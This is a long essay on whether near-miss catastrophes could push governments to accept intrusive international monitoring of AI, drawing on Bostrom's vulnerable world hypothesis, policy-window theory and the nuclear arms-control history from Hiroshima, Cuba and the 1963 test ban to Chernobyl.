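# Near-miss catastrophes as triggers for global preventive governance

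## Why a near-catastrophe might make intrusive monitoring possible

Preventive governance means rules and institutions that stop a catastrophic act before anyone commits it, which requires finding the plot, the pathogen or the unsafe machine in time. Governments do a fair amount of this at home but are far less willing to let outsiders do it to them. They most resist intrusive monitoring, which is outside inspection or surveillance that a state or company cannot refuse at will and that covers activities it has not declared.

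Artificial intelligence raises the question of whether that resistance could give way. Suppose AI systems put mass destruction within reach of a small group or one careless developer, and the technology is offence-dominant, meaning that attacking is much easier or cheaper than defending. Since no country could absorb the attempts, each one would have to be caught during its preparation, wherever it began. A hegemon, a state strong enough to impose rules on the others and bear the cost of enforcing them, might set up the necessary monitoring alone. If the leading states are roughly equal in power, none of them can, and the monitoring has to come from an agreement among governments that now refuse it. The hope is that they would change their minds after a near miss, an event that could have become a catastrophe but did not because of luck, timely action or limited means.

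Most existing international AI governance is not binding, let alone backed by inspections. In 2024 the United Nations estimated that only seven states were party to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred were party to none. Chesterman (2026) cites that count in *Architecture Without an Architect?* and adds that in discussions at a UN summit that year there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious.

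In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) writes that serious restraint would require states to gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, forbid training runs above a set amount of computation, and let their rivals verify that they had done so. Verification is the main obstacle, because even a government with nothing to hide would have to show its rivals that its military sites contain no secret chips. Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept this today, but more likely to if they come to believe that the alternative is a race to catastrophe. The START treaties provide some precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite their deep distrust of each other.

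### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) explains why prevention might need monitoring on this scale. The paper compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were destructive enough to do this, but a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make one. In that case, secrecy would have failed within years and many cities would have been destroyed.

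The hypothesis is that at some level of technology devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
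- Limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism solves coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives. Most people and governments pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent lasting over a decade. By comparison, the two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and world GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression.

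The argument depends heavily on the residual. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Halving the residual through persuasion or treatment would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by perhaps only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many willing people it would take to bring down civilisation with a future technology. The number could be one or many thousands, and Bostrom treats each tenfold step as about equally likely. Halving the residual moves it by only 0.3 of a tenfold step (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30). That removes about 10 per cent of the dangerous possibilities if the uncertainty spans three steps, and 5 per cent if it spans six.

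Better policing addresses the lone attacker, and global governance addresses states whose incentives push them towards a first strike or a reckless race. Some dangers need both. If a single release of an engineered pathogen could kill billions, one country without adequate controls would be enough for a catastrophe, even if it had declined them to protect its citizens' privacy. Bostrom illustrates the extreme form of policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software screens the feed, and officers review whatever looks suspicious. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He does not recommend building it. He acknowledges that it could entrench a despot and that a captured world government might never allow a correction, and he leaves open whether the benefits would outweigh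 the risks.

It also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. In a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had not seen any data series showing individuals or small groups becoming more destructive over time. The post quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who looked for such a trend and found no strong one. This is a fair answer to anyone who says the trend has already begun, but a weaker one to the worry about a sudden discovery. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium, each grain under a thin inert coat. Fire would be essentially unknown there, and the planet's safety record excellent, until somebody understood enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a spark. Politically, though, whether the hypothesis is true matters less than whether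 governments come to believe some version of it.

### What a shock could change, and how quickly

A warning shot is any event that makes a larger future danger plain to the public or to governments. Bostrom expects that after "several spectacular warning shots" people would probably see the risk very clearly and would become willing to take extreme measures. In his hypothetical world where nuclear bombs are easy to make, there would likely be strong public support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter after a few great cities were destroyed. Without such evidence, the will to act "may never materialize".

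This helps the case for near misses less than it seems to. The warning shots in the example destroy more than one city. The passage is also about what a government would do to its own population, and Bostrom is much more pessimistic about what governments would agree to with each other. The Cold War superpowers lived for decades under a threat that all sides accepted was real, and the world spent well over ten trillion dollars on nuclear arms, yet the result was only limited disarmament. Fear could well lead governments to monitor their own populations long before they accept foreign inspectors.

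Chesterman argues more broadly that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis": the League of Nations came out of the First World War, the United Nations out of the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency out of the fear that followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. These were actual catastrophes, so they provide little direct evidence about near misses. "Requires" is also not quite right, since Chesterman credits the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as swift action taken without a war. By contrast, action on climate change has been slow despite fairly clear scientific agreement on the problem.

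A near-catastrophe can speed up treaty negotiations, but it does not extend the time available for them. A treaty's supporters have to explain why it is needed, answer objections, negotiate the terms and details, and set up the institutions to carry it out, and a single holdout can delay matters for decades. All of this has to happen between the moment the danger is clear to everyone and the last moment at which the measures would still work. Bostrom warns that this interval could be short and "could even be negative". It is negative if the danger leaves room for denial until too late, or if officials cannot explain it publicly without revealing how to cause it. He therefore calls it "problematic" to rely on cooperation improvised once a danger comes into view, and considers monitoring powers that governments would build in advance and keep unused.

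Barnett gives reasons to think the deadline for AI could pass unnoticed. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, but the finished model runs on only a few. Nobody knows how to prove to another state that every copy of a model is gone. If the model that frightened the world had already leaked, inspectors would have to watch small clusters of chips everywhere. The computation needed to train a model of a given capability also falls each year, by a factor of between three and sixty according to published estimates. Other things equal, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train now would take a single chip after about eight years at the slow rate and a little over two at the fast one. Barnett sees no reliable sign that would mark the point of no return, after which governments could no longer restrain the technology even if they agreed to.

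The hypothesis that a near-catastrophe could make intrusive monitoring possible is plausible but conditional. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that pauses, limits on deployment and mandatory oversight look infeasible now and may become discussable only after a concrete incident. The essay is probably right to claim no more than discussion, because whether discussion leads to binding rules depends on what else is in place at the time.

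### Policy windows

Political scientists' standard account of why public alarm so often produces no law comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book on how issues reached the agenda of the US federal government. According to *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016), attention to a problem, the supply of workable solutions, and politicians' willingness to act develop more or less independently. A policy window is the short period when all three are present at once, so that large changes can pass. Many such windows open, but most close before anyone uses them.

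Kingdon found that a solution usually has to exist before officials notice the problem, rather than being commissioned in response. Attention can shift to a new subject overnight, but a serious proposal takes years of what he called softening, in which specialists circulate it, estimate its cost, trim it and make it acceptable to one another. Its advocates, whom Kingdon called "policy entrepreneurs", then wait for a problem to attach it to. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention to a problem may last only if policymakers already know of a solution, and that attention to even a major event may fade quickly unless the event confirms an existing worry.

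*Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, reports that support for stricter gun laws in the United States can jump by up to 20 per cent after a mass shooting, but public interest generally fades within a month. Universal background checks have drawn more than 90 per cent support in polls. Congress still failed to act because political conditions were unfavourable, even though the problem was clear and a solution was available.

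Intrusive monitoring of AI is in a worse position on the second count. According to Barnett, the tools for checking what a chip is doing are still prototypes and demonstrations, and they must be able to withstand attack by a state. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* observes that a crisis often ends with policies that are "ready and perceived to be easy". If a shock came before the technical work was finished, governments would be more likely to agree to a hotline, which is easy, than to take the harder step of giving rivals access to their military data centres.

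Kingdon was also describing a single government. An international agreement needs policy windows to open in several countries at once and stay open until the slowest government has signed. Scholars have applied his framework to the European Union and the UN, with mixed rigour. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, reports the complaint that the framework's users use the same terms but define them differently. A framework that loose can explain almost any outcome after the fact, so it is more useful as a source of questions, such as whether a solution was already available and who was promoting it.

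### Near misses, disasters and demonstrations

The term "warning shot" covers events that persuade people in different ways. In a near miss the harm never arrives, so people can disagree about whether it was ever coming. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes how people can conclude either that disaster was close or that nothing bad happened. Early AI failures are also less persuasive because they look amateurish, and people find a machine that plots badly funny.

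*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a common prediction that a "limited, sub-existential disaster" would be AI's "Chernobyl moment". The deaths would be hard to deny, but people could still misread what they imply. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a clear AI disaster would almost necessarily come from a much weaker system than one able to kill everybody, so it may not point to the real danger at all. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study in which sceptics raised their estimate of the risk from 0.10 to 0.25 per cent when they considered a scenario where escalating AI incidents killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. That small increase is discouraging for anyone who wants to convince sceptics about extinction, but less so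 for monitoring, because a government could demand inspections after 100,000 deaths without believing in extinction at all.

A demonstration of capability shows what a technology can do without harming anyone. Its great advantage is that researchers can stage one deliberately, but the public may not notice it. *Warning shots*, a post about AI risk and public understanding, compares successive AI models to racing cars, which look the same from the trackside at 150 miles an hour as at 400.

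A full catastrophe would persuade nearly everyone that intrusive monitoring was needed, but only after the harm that monitoring was meant to prevent. A catastrophe that crossed Bostrom's threshold might also leave few institutions able to respond.

A real event can fit more than one description. In 1954 American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to yield 6 megatons and at most 8. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. The test was a limited disaster, since its fallout poisoned the people of nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and it was certainly a demonstration. Bostrom also sees luck in it, because physicists had relied on another calculation to rule out igniting the atmosphere before the first nuclear test in 1945, and that one happened to be correct.

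### How to compare one shock with another

Researchers don't yet know which shocks lead to effective change. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists this as an open question and calls for historical case studies. Comparing cases requires a common measure of the outcome. Whether an agreement followed is too crude a measure, because an agreement can set up a telephone line or give inspectors the right to open any door. The scale below ranks outcomes by how much outsiders can observe inside a country.

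| Level | What states accept | What it could look like for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No agreement | Each government watches its own developers, or does not |
| 1 | Notification or a communication line | A hotline for serious AI incidents |
| 2 | Reports by states about themselves | Governments exchange lists of their large data centres |
| 3 | Inspection of declared sites | Inspectors visit the data centres on the lists |
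| 4 | Inspection that reaches undeclared sites | Inspectors may look for unlisted chips, including at military sites |
| 5 | Continuous monitoring of private activity | Devices report at all times what companies run on their chips |

Intrusive monitoring begins at level 4. The regime Barnett outlines needs levels 4 and 5 together, and the High-tech Panopticon is level 5 applied to people instead of chips. Sharing data-centre locations, which Barnett suggests as a diplomatic first step, is level 2. The scale is only a ranking, and the step from 3 to 4 is politically much larger than the step from 1 to 2. A high level on paper also does not show whether the monitoring is enforced.

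Eight questions, asked of every case, help to explain why a shock ended at one level and not another:

- How close did it come? The less obvious the danger, the easier it is to conclude that the existing safeguards worked.
- Who knew at the time? A near miss that stays secret can frighten a president and leave voters and other governments unmoved.
- Did the people who had to act agree on the cause? Establishing this to their satisfaction is called attribution, and without it each side can blame something that costs it nothing to fix.
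- What solution was ready? A draft text, a working instrument and an existing agency all count.
- Who led? Chesterman complains that a 600-page book on governing AI, by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, uses the word "we" more than 400 times without explaining why those who hold power would act.
- How many months passed before states had an agreed text? Negotiators may not have many.
- How intrusive was the result, on the scale from 0 to 5?
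- Did it last? After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, governments on several continents set up AI safety institutes. Within two years, Chesterman notes, Britain and the United States had renamed theirs, and the 2025 summit had dropped "safety" from its title in favour of "action".

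## Nuclear weapons: Hiroshima in 1945 and the Cuban missile crisis in 1962

The atomic bombs dropped in August 1945 showed every government what a nuclear weapon could do to a city, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. After each event, the two countries negotiated over admitting foreign inspectors but failed to agree. They were able to reach the agreements of 1963 because those didn't require inspectors.

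### A plan to put atomic energy under one owner

The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, a catastrophe for the people who lived there, clearly showed the rest of the world what nuclear weapons could do. Nobody disputed what had destroyed the cities or who had done it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe a public that expected the next great war to wipe out cities and kill millions. The war that had just ended also made people more willing to consider drastic changes to world politics, and the atomic scientists, who were suddenly famous, campaigned for such changes.

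Some proposals for international control of atomic weapons were made before the bomb was built. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to open talks with Moscow before an arms race began. That September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of American wartime science, recommended inspections by an international organisation and warned that other countries could catch up within four years. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to work out a scheme. The State Department asked a small group of consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, what the United States should propose.

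Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) began by trying to design an inspection system, but concluded unanimously in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that inspection alone could not work. Historians call this the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Acheson, the under secretary of state who oversaw the work, and Lilienthal, the consultants' chairman.

The first difficulty with inspection was technical, because making fuel for power stations and making explosives for bombs involve nearly the same steps for most of the way. Inspectors could not simply look for forbidden machinery and would have to follow the material through every stage from the mine onwards. One diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. They would also have to understand the science as well as the people they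 were checking did, since nobody can search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they don't know. Few good scientists would want such a dreary job. As long as each nation ran its own plants, each would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from nations. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the mines, refineries and plants that produced fissionable material, while governments and companies could do safer work under licence. Inspectors would no longer have to work out what a plant was for, because any such plant outside the Authority would be a violation. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no single state could seize them all if the scheme collapsed.

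The plan for international control depended on the fact that a bomb programme needs uranium. Barnard and colleagues acknowledged that control would have been vastly harder if atomic energy could have been obtained from clay or iron. They also relied on the belief that the Authority could "denature" the fuel it gave to power stations, making it useless for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe note that this is not technically possible.

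The financier Bernard Baruch, as American delegate, presented a modified version to the UN Commission on 14 June 1946. According to his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the Authority would have three kinds of power:

- Ownership or management of everything dangerous. This covered plants making fissionable material in dangerous quantities, the material itself, and all research on atomic explosives. The Authority would also bring the world's uranium and thorium under its "dominion", on terms that could vary from one deposit to the next.
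- Licensing of the rest, including research reactors, radioactive tracers and some power production.
- Inspection of what it licensed, with guaranteed access for its staff, and continuous surveys of raw materials to catch secret mining.

If adopted in full, this proposal would have reached level 4 on the intrusiveness scale. In some respects it would have gone past level 5, because the Authority would have run the most dangerous plants itself.

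Baruch's most famous addition was that no state should be able to veto its own punishment for breaking the agreement. The UN Charter allows each of the five permanent members of the Security Council to veto action against itself. A country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate. But the demand was less important than it sounded because, as Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace pointed out, if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever happened in the Security Council. Baruch had told the American public that the veto was the central issue, however, which made it hard to compromise.

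### Inspection first or disarmament first

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan that put disarmament first. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, a UN committee would monitor compliance, and the Security Council veto would stay. Only the United States had atomic weapons, so only it would have had to disarm. At the end of July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a private meeting of the Commission's control committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

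The order of control and disarmament mattered because either order left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Authority would start by surveying raw materials, and the United States would stop making bombs only once the system of control was working. The Soviet Union would therefore have to reveal its resources while the United States could still withdraw, keeping its bombs and knowing more about where to target them. Wallace compared this to asking the Soviets to show their only two cards, their uranium and the state of their research, before the United States decided whether to continue the game.

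Gromyko's proposed sequence had the opposite problem. American troops were going home while the Soviet army remained in Europe, so the United States would have given up its main counterweight to that army in return for a promise. The Commission's majority argued that a ban alone could not protect countries that obeyed it against countries that broke it (Wilson Center, 1946).

An obvious compromise was to do both at once. By January 1952 the Soviet Union had its own bombs. An American summary in the ICAAD archive of nuclear documents records that the Soviets were by then proposing this compromise, though with limits on what the inspectors could interfere in.

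Better timing might not have been enough. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a trade-off between transparency and security, drawing on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Inspections thorough enough to convince Washington that the Soviet Union had no secret bomb programme would also have shown the Americans how to attack the country. Stalin also saw foreign inspectors as a threat to his regime. Perhaps no level of access would have satisfied Washington and still been acceptable to Moscow.

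There is also good reason to doubt that either government meant its offer. The consultants certainly believed in their proposal, but Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by mid-1946 the Truman administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* does, however, describe some movement on inspection in his papers. In October 1946 a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. A few weeks later Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where his government had a veto. He seems more likely to have been repairing a weak debating position than changing his mind. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have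 given up the bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not either.

At the end of December 1946, the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council, the proposals were never carried out, so the outcome sixteen months after Hiroshima was level 0.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Bush and Conant had predicted roughly this timing, but many officials had expected the American monopoly to last much longer and saw little urgency. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs to give up in 1947, but by 1959 the two countries together had more than 10,000.

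Between 1945 and 1949 the United States came closer to nuclear hegemony than any country has before or since, and some people wanted it to use that position to coerce the Soviet Union. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that Moscow accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known as a pacifist, also called for threatening war. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the government's restraint partly to a war-weary public and partly to overconfidence in the American lead. The nuclear monopoly was therefore not enough to get inspectors into the Soviet Union, at least for a government unwilling to start a war over it.

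Zaidi and Dafoe call this failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several sufficient causes, including Stalin's intentions and the quarrels over Poland, Germany and Iran. The shock alone was therefore not to blame. Hiroshima made an extraordinary plan respectable within ten months, but it did not change what either government thought it needed for its own security, and it probably made the bomb seem more necessary to Stalin.

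### How close Cuba came

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, which the administration called a quarantine. On 24 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to Kennedy condemning the blockade as an act of aggression that was leading towards nuclear war. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) describes a letter of 27 October in which Kennedy offered to lift the blockade and pledge not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed the missiles. Khrushchev accepted the next day.

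The Cuban missile crisis was a near miss in the full sense, and a public one, but Washington did not know about some of the worst dangers. Kennedy's military advisers were urging him to invade Cuba, where Soviet forces had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. American participants learned of those weapons only in 1992. On 27 October, American destroyers dropped signalling charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. An officer on board later recounted that the captain wanted to fire it and that a colleague, Vasili Arkhipov, helped calm him down. The story became widely known in 2002, and other veterans have disputed parts of it. The crisis was more dangerous than Kennedy knew, but these dangers cannot explain what the Americans agreed to in 1963, because they were not yet aware of them.

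Inspection was a problem even in settling the missile crisis. Kennedy wanted the United Nations to supervise the removal of the missiles, but Fidel Castro refused to admit inspectors, so American ships and aircraft counted the missiles on the decks of departing Soviet freighters. The settlement also stayed informal, and a later American memorandum in the collection of the State Department's Office of the Historian describes the understanding as "never formally buttoned down".

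The first formal agreement after the crisis was the hotline of June 1963, a level 1 measure that set up a teletype link between Washington and Moscow. During the crisis, messages had taken hours to arrive and could be out of date by then. The hotline was a simple fix for this delay, and it didn't require either government to reveal anything about its forces.

### Why the test ban left out underground tests

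The second agreement, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, outer space and under water. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had been seeking a comprehensive ban, which would also have covered underground tests, since 1958.

Underground tests were a problem because they can look like earthquakes. Instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect a tremor but could not always identify its cause, so the Americans wanted the right to inspect the sites of some suspicious events each year. Khrushchev maintained that more than three visits would amount to spying. The two leaders' letters and the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official account of the talks, show how the positions changed.

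| Period | Inspections a year, American and British position | Inspections a year, Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 to mid-1962 | 12 to 20 (American figure) | 3 at first, then none |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 (American figure) | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | None, if underground tests stay legal | None |

Khrushchev made the December offer less than two months after the crisis. In a letter of 19 December, he wrote that now that the Cuban crisis was over, it should be possible to settle the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests. He also believed he was accepting an American proposal. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, without an interpreter, and the Soviets understood that two to four inspections would be enough. Dean insisted that he had mentioned only eight to ten, with just two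 required in areas without earthquakes. In the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, Dean recalled that it was Kuznetsov who had asked about two or three.

Kennedy corrected the number in his reply, *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963). Khrushchev wanted to limit inspections to earthquake zones, but Kennedy thought a tremor anywhere else was more suspicious. Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precaution against inspectors spying on their way to a site. They also discussed sealed, unmanned seismic stations, known as black boxes. Khrushchev had suggested three, all outside the most active earthquake zones, and in January he agreed to move two of them. He would not accept more than three inspections. In April the United States and Britain came down to seven inspections and seven stations, according to the LBJ Presidential Library (2025),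 and the negotiations stalled.

Khrushchev's post-crisis offer of inspections is the best evidence in either case that a near miss can soften resistance to inspection. The inspectors would have gone wherever a suspicious tremor came from, including places the Soviet Union had never declared, so these visits count as level 4, though there would have been only two or three a year. But Khrushchev had mentioned three inspections before the crisis, and Moscow had withdrawn that offer, so it was renewing an old offer out of fear, not making a better one.

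On 15 July 1963 the American envoy, Averell Harriman, and the British minister Lord Hailsham met Khrushchev in Moscow. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes Harriman's report that Khrushchev "would not permit any inspection", which withdrew his earlier offer of two or three. There was "obviously no use arguing", so Harriman and Hailsham said they would accept a ban on all but underground tests. Countries could check compliance with that from outside each other's borders. As the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, leaving underground tests out of the ban removed the need for inspectors, and the three governments had a text by 25 July. They signed it on 5 August, a little over nine months after the crisis, and the US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

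The treaty scores 0 on the intrusiveness scale, lower than the hotline, because it let nobody see anything they could not already see. Yet it was binding, and it stopped most of the fallout from American, British and Soviet tests. It did little to slow the arms race. The National Security Archive, a research centre that publishes declassified documents, concludes that the treaty made underground testing routine and so helped the superpowers develop new weapons.

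It is hard to say how much the Cuban missile crisis contributed to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had publicly proposed a limited ban on 27 August 1962, before the crisis began. Public pressure for a ban had begun even earlier, mainly because of concern about fallout, especially after the American test Castle Bravo in 1954. Robert Williams and Paul Viotti, scholars quoted by the Nuclear Museum, call the treaty "a direct response" to concern about environmental damage and do not mention Cuba in that passage.

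But as the crisis ended, Kennedy and Khrushchev both wrote of making new efforts on arms control, and Kennedy hoped for "real progress" now that they were stepping back from danger. Glenn Seaborg, who headed the US Atomic Energy Commission, remembered Kennedy as more committed to the test ban afterwards. The crisis probably gave the leaders the will to finish an agreement already developed through concern about fallout and four years of diplomacy. This is very close to Kingdon's account of a policy window, and it may explain why the ban was limited, since the limited version was the one that was ready.

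### The slower path to inspections

Inspectors did eventually enter many countries under treaties that followed Cuba, though hardly ever the superpowers.

The first of these treaties came from Latin America, where governments had just watched two outside powers nearly start a nuclear war in their region. In April 1963 the presidents of Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Ecuador and Mexico announced that they would work for a regional ban on nuclear weapons. The Treaty of Tlatelolco followed in February 1967. It required its members to accept safeguards, the inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material is not going into weapons. This requirement is level 3, and the treaty also provided for special inspections when one member suspected another of cheating, which on paper reaches level 4. The treaty's link to the crisis is fairly direct, although Brazil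 had raised the idea at the United Nations shortly before the crisis. Cuba did not become a full member until 2002.

The origins of the Non-Proliferation Treaty are more mixed. In December 1962 US secretary of state Dean Rusk began asking allies about an agreement not to pass nuclear weapons to other countries. Britain was in favour, while France and West Germany had reservations. The Soviet Union was unenthusiastic because of American nuclear arrangements within NATO. When Harriman raised the subject in Moscow in July 1963, Khrushchev and Gromyko showed no interest. The Office of the Historian nevertheless traces the 1968 treaty back to Rusk's initiative.

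An essay in the newsletter The Option Space gives the crisis a larger role, treating the hotline and the test ban as "scaffolding" for the Non-Proliferation Treaty and for the later limits on American and Soviet missiles. This seems partly right, because the two governments had learned that they could make a bargain and keep it. But the treaty came almost six years after the crisis, in 1968, and China's 1964 bomb test had given Washington and Moscow a shared interest in stopping other countries from getting the bomb. Ireland had also been promoting the idea at the United Nations since 1958 and had won a unanimous resolution in 1961, the year before the crisis. The crisis probably brought the treaty forward, but there would very likely have been one without it.

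The Non-Proliferation Treaty reached level 3, higher than anything the superpowers had accepted for themselves. States without nuclear weapons agreed to inspections of the nuclear material they declared, but the five states that had already tested weapons had no such duty. Level 4 powers came only with the inspection rules of 1997, after Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from inspectors. The Soviet Union did not open its missile bases to American inspectors until the INF Treaty of 1987. The countries that had caused the Cuban crisis thus wanted most inspections to take place in other countries. This is a discouraging precedent for AI, because the most dangerous systems would presumably be in the countries most able to refuse inspections.

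### What the nuclear comparison can tell us about AI

Writers on AI governance often draw on this history, though some doubt that the comparison is useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use it. The usual objection is that the two technologies are too different. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device, while AI is useful almost everywhere, and much of it is software that private companies develop and change quickly. People also agreed far more about the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima than they do about the danger of AI.

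Zaidi and Dafoe add a difference between nuclear weapons and AI that affects bargaining. Once a country is sure it can strike back after an attack, additional nuclear weapons benefit it less and less. Nobody can see a comparable plateau for AI. If every advance keeps adding to a country's power, the country gives up more by accepting a limit and gains more by secretly violating it.

Much of the recent work comparing AI with nuclear weapons concentrates on physical materials. Several proposals that Hatz reviews would treat advanced chips as the uranium of AI, since few companies can make them and inspectors can count them. The comparison is useful, but chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to detect, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a trained model, which anyone can copy once it leaks. Barnard and colleagues could build their whole plan around uranium because no discovery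 was likely to make it unnecessary. Barnett's figures on the falling amount of computation needed for a given capability suggest that the same can't be assumed of AI chips. AI may be closer to the situation the consultants were relieved not to face, in which materials as common as clay and iron could take the place of uranium.

Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy can be useful without supplying a template. The reasons a plan failed can be instructive, and bold proposals for AI are easier to discuss because serious officials once proposed international ownership of an entire industry. This is right, but the Baruch Plan was discussed and still failed. Boudreaux and colleagues offer a more useful warning in a 2025 study that Hatz reviews. They argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only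 when both superpowers were vulnerable and both gained from stopping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. A proposal to freeze AI development while one country is ahead would face the same objection the Soviet Union raised, however frightening the incident that prompted it.

Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz also reviews, is more hopeful about verification. He thinks checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance. The test ban talks support his point about developing methods early. By April 1963 the two sides differed by four or five inspections a year, and the Americans wanted the extra visits largely because their seismologists could not reliably tell a Soviet explosion from an earthquake. Better instruments would have reduced the number of inspections Khrushchev had to accept,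 though he would still have distrusted the inspectors.

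## Chernobyl and the nuclear accident conventions of 1986

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. Five months later the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted two binding conventions, one on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and one on helping a country that has had one. The Limited Test Ban Treaty took longer, coming nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. Chernobyl was a full-scale disaster, but it followed a near miss at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania seven years earlier, without which the conventions would probably have taken longer.

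### Drafts left over from Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 the core of a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station overheated and partly melted. The containment building held in nearly all the radiation, and nobody was physically injured. Buyers still lost confidence, and that year they ordered eight new nuclear plants worldwide and cancelled fourteen earlier orders (Fischer, *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1997).

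In the United States, regulators tightened their rules on operator training and emergency planning. The industry also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which collects reports of mishaps at American plants and shares the lessons. Its members had good reason to care about each other's safety, since another accident at any plant might have ended the whole industry.

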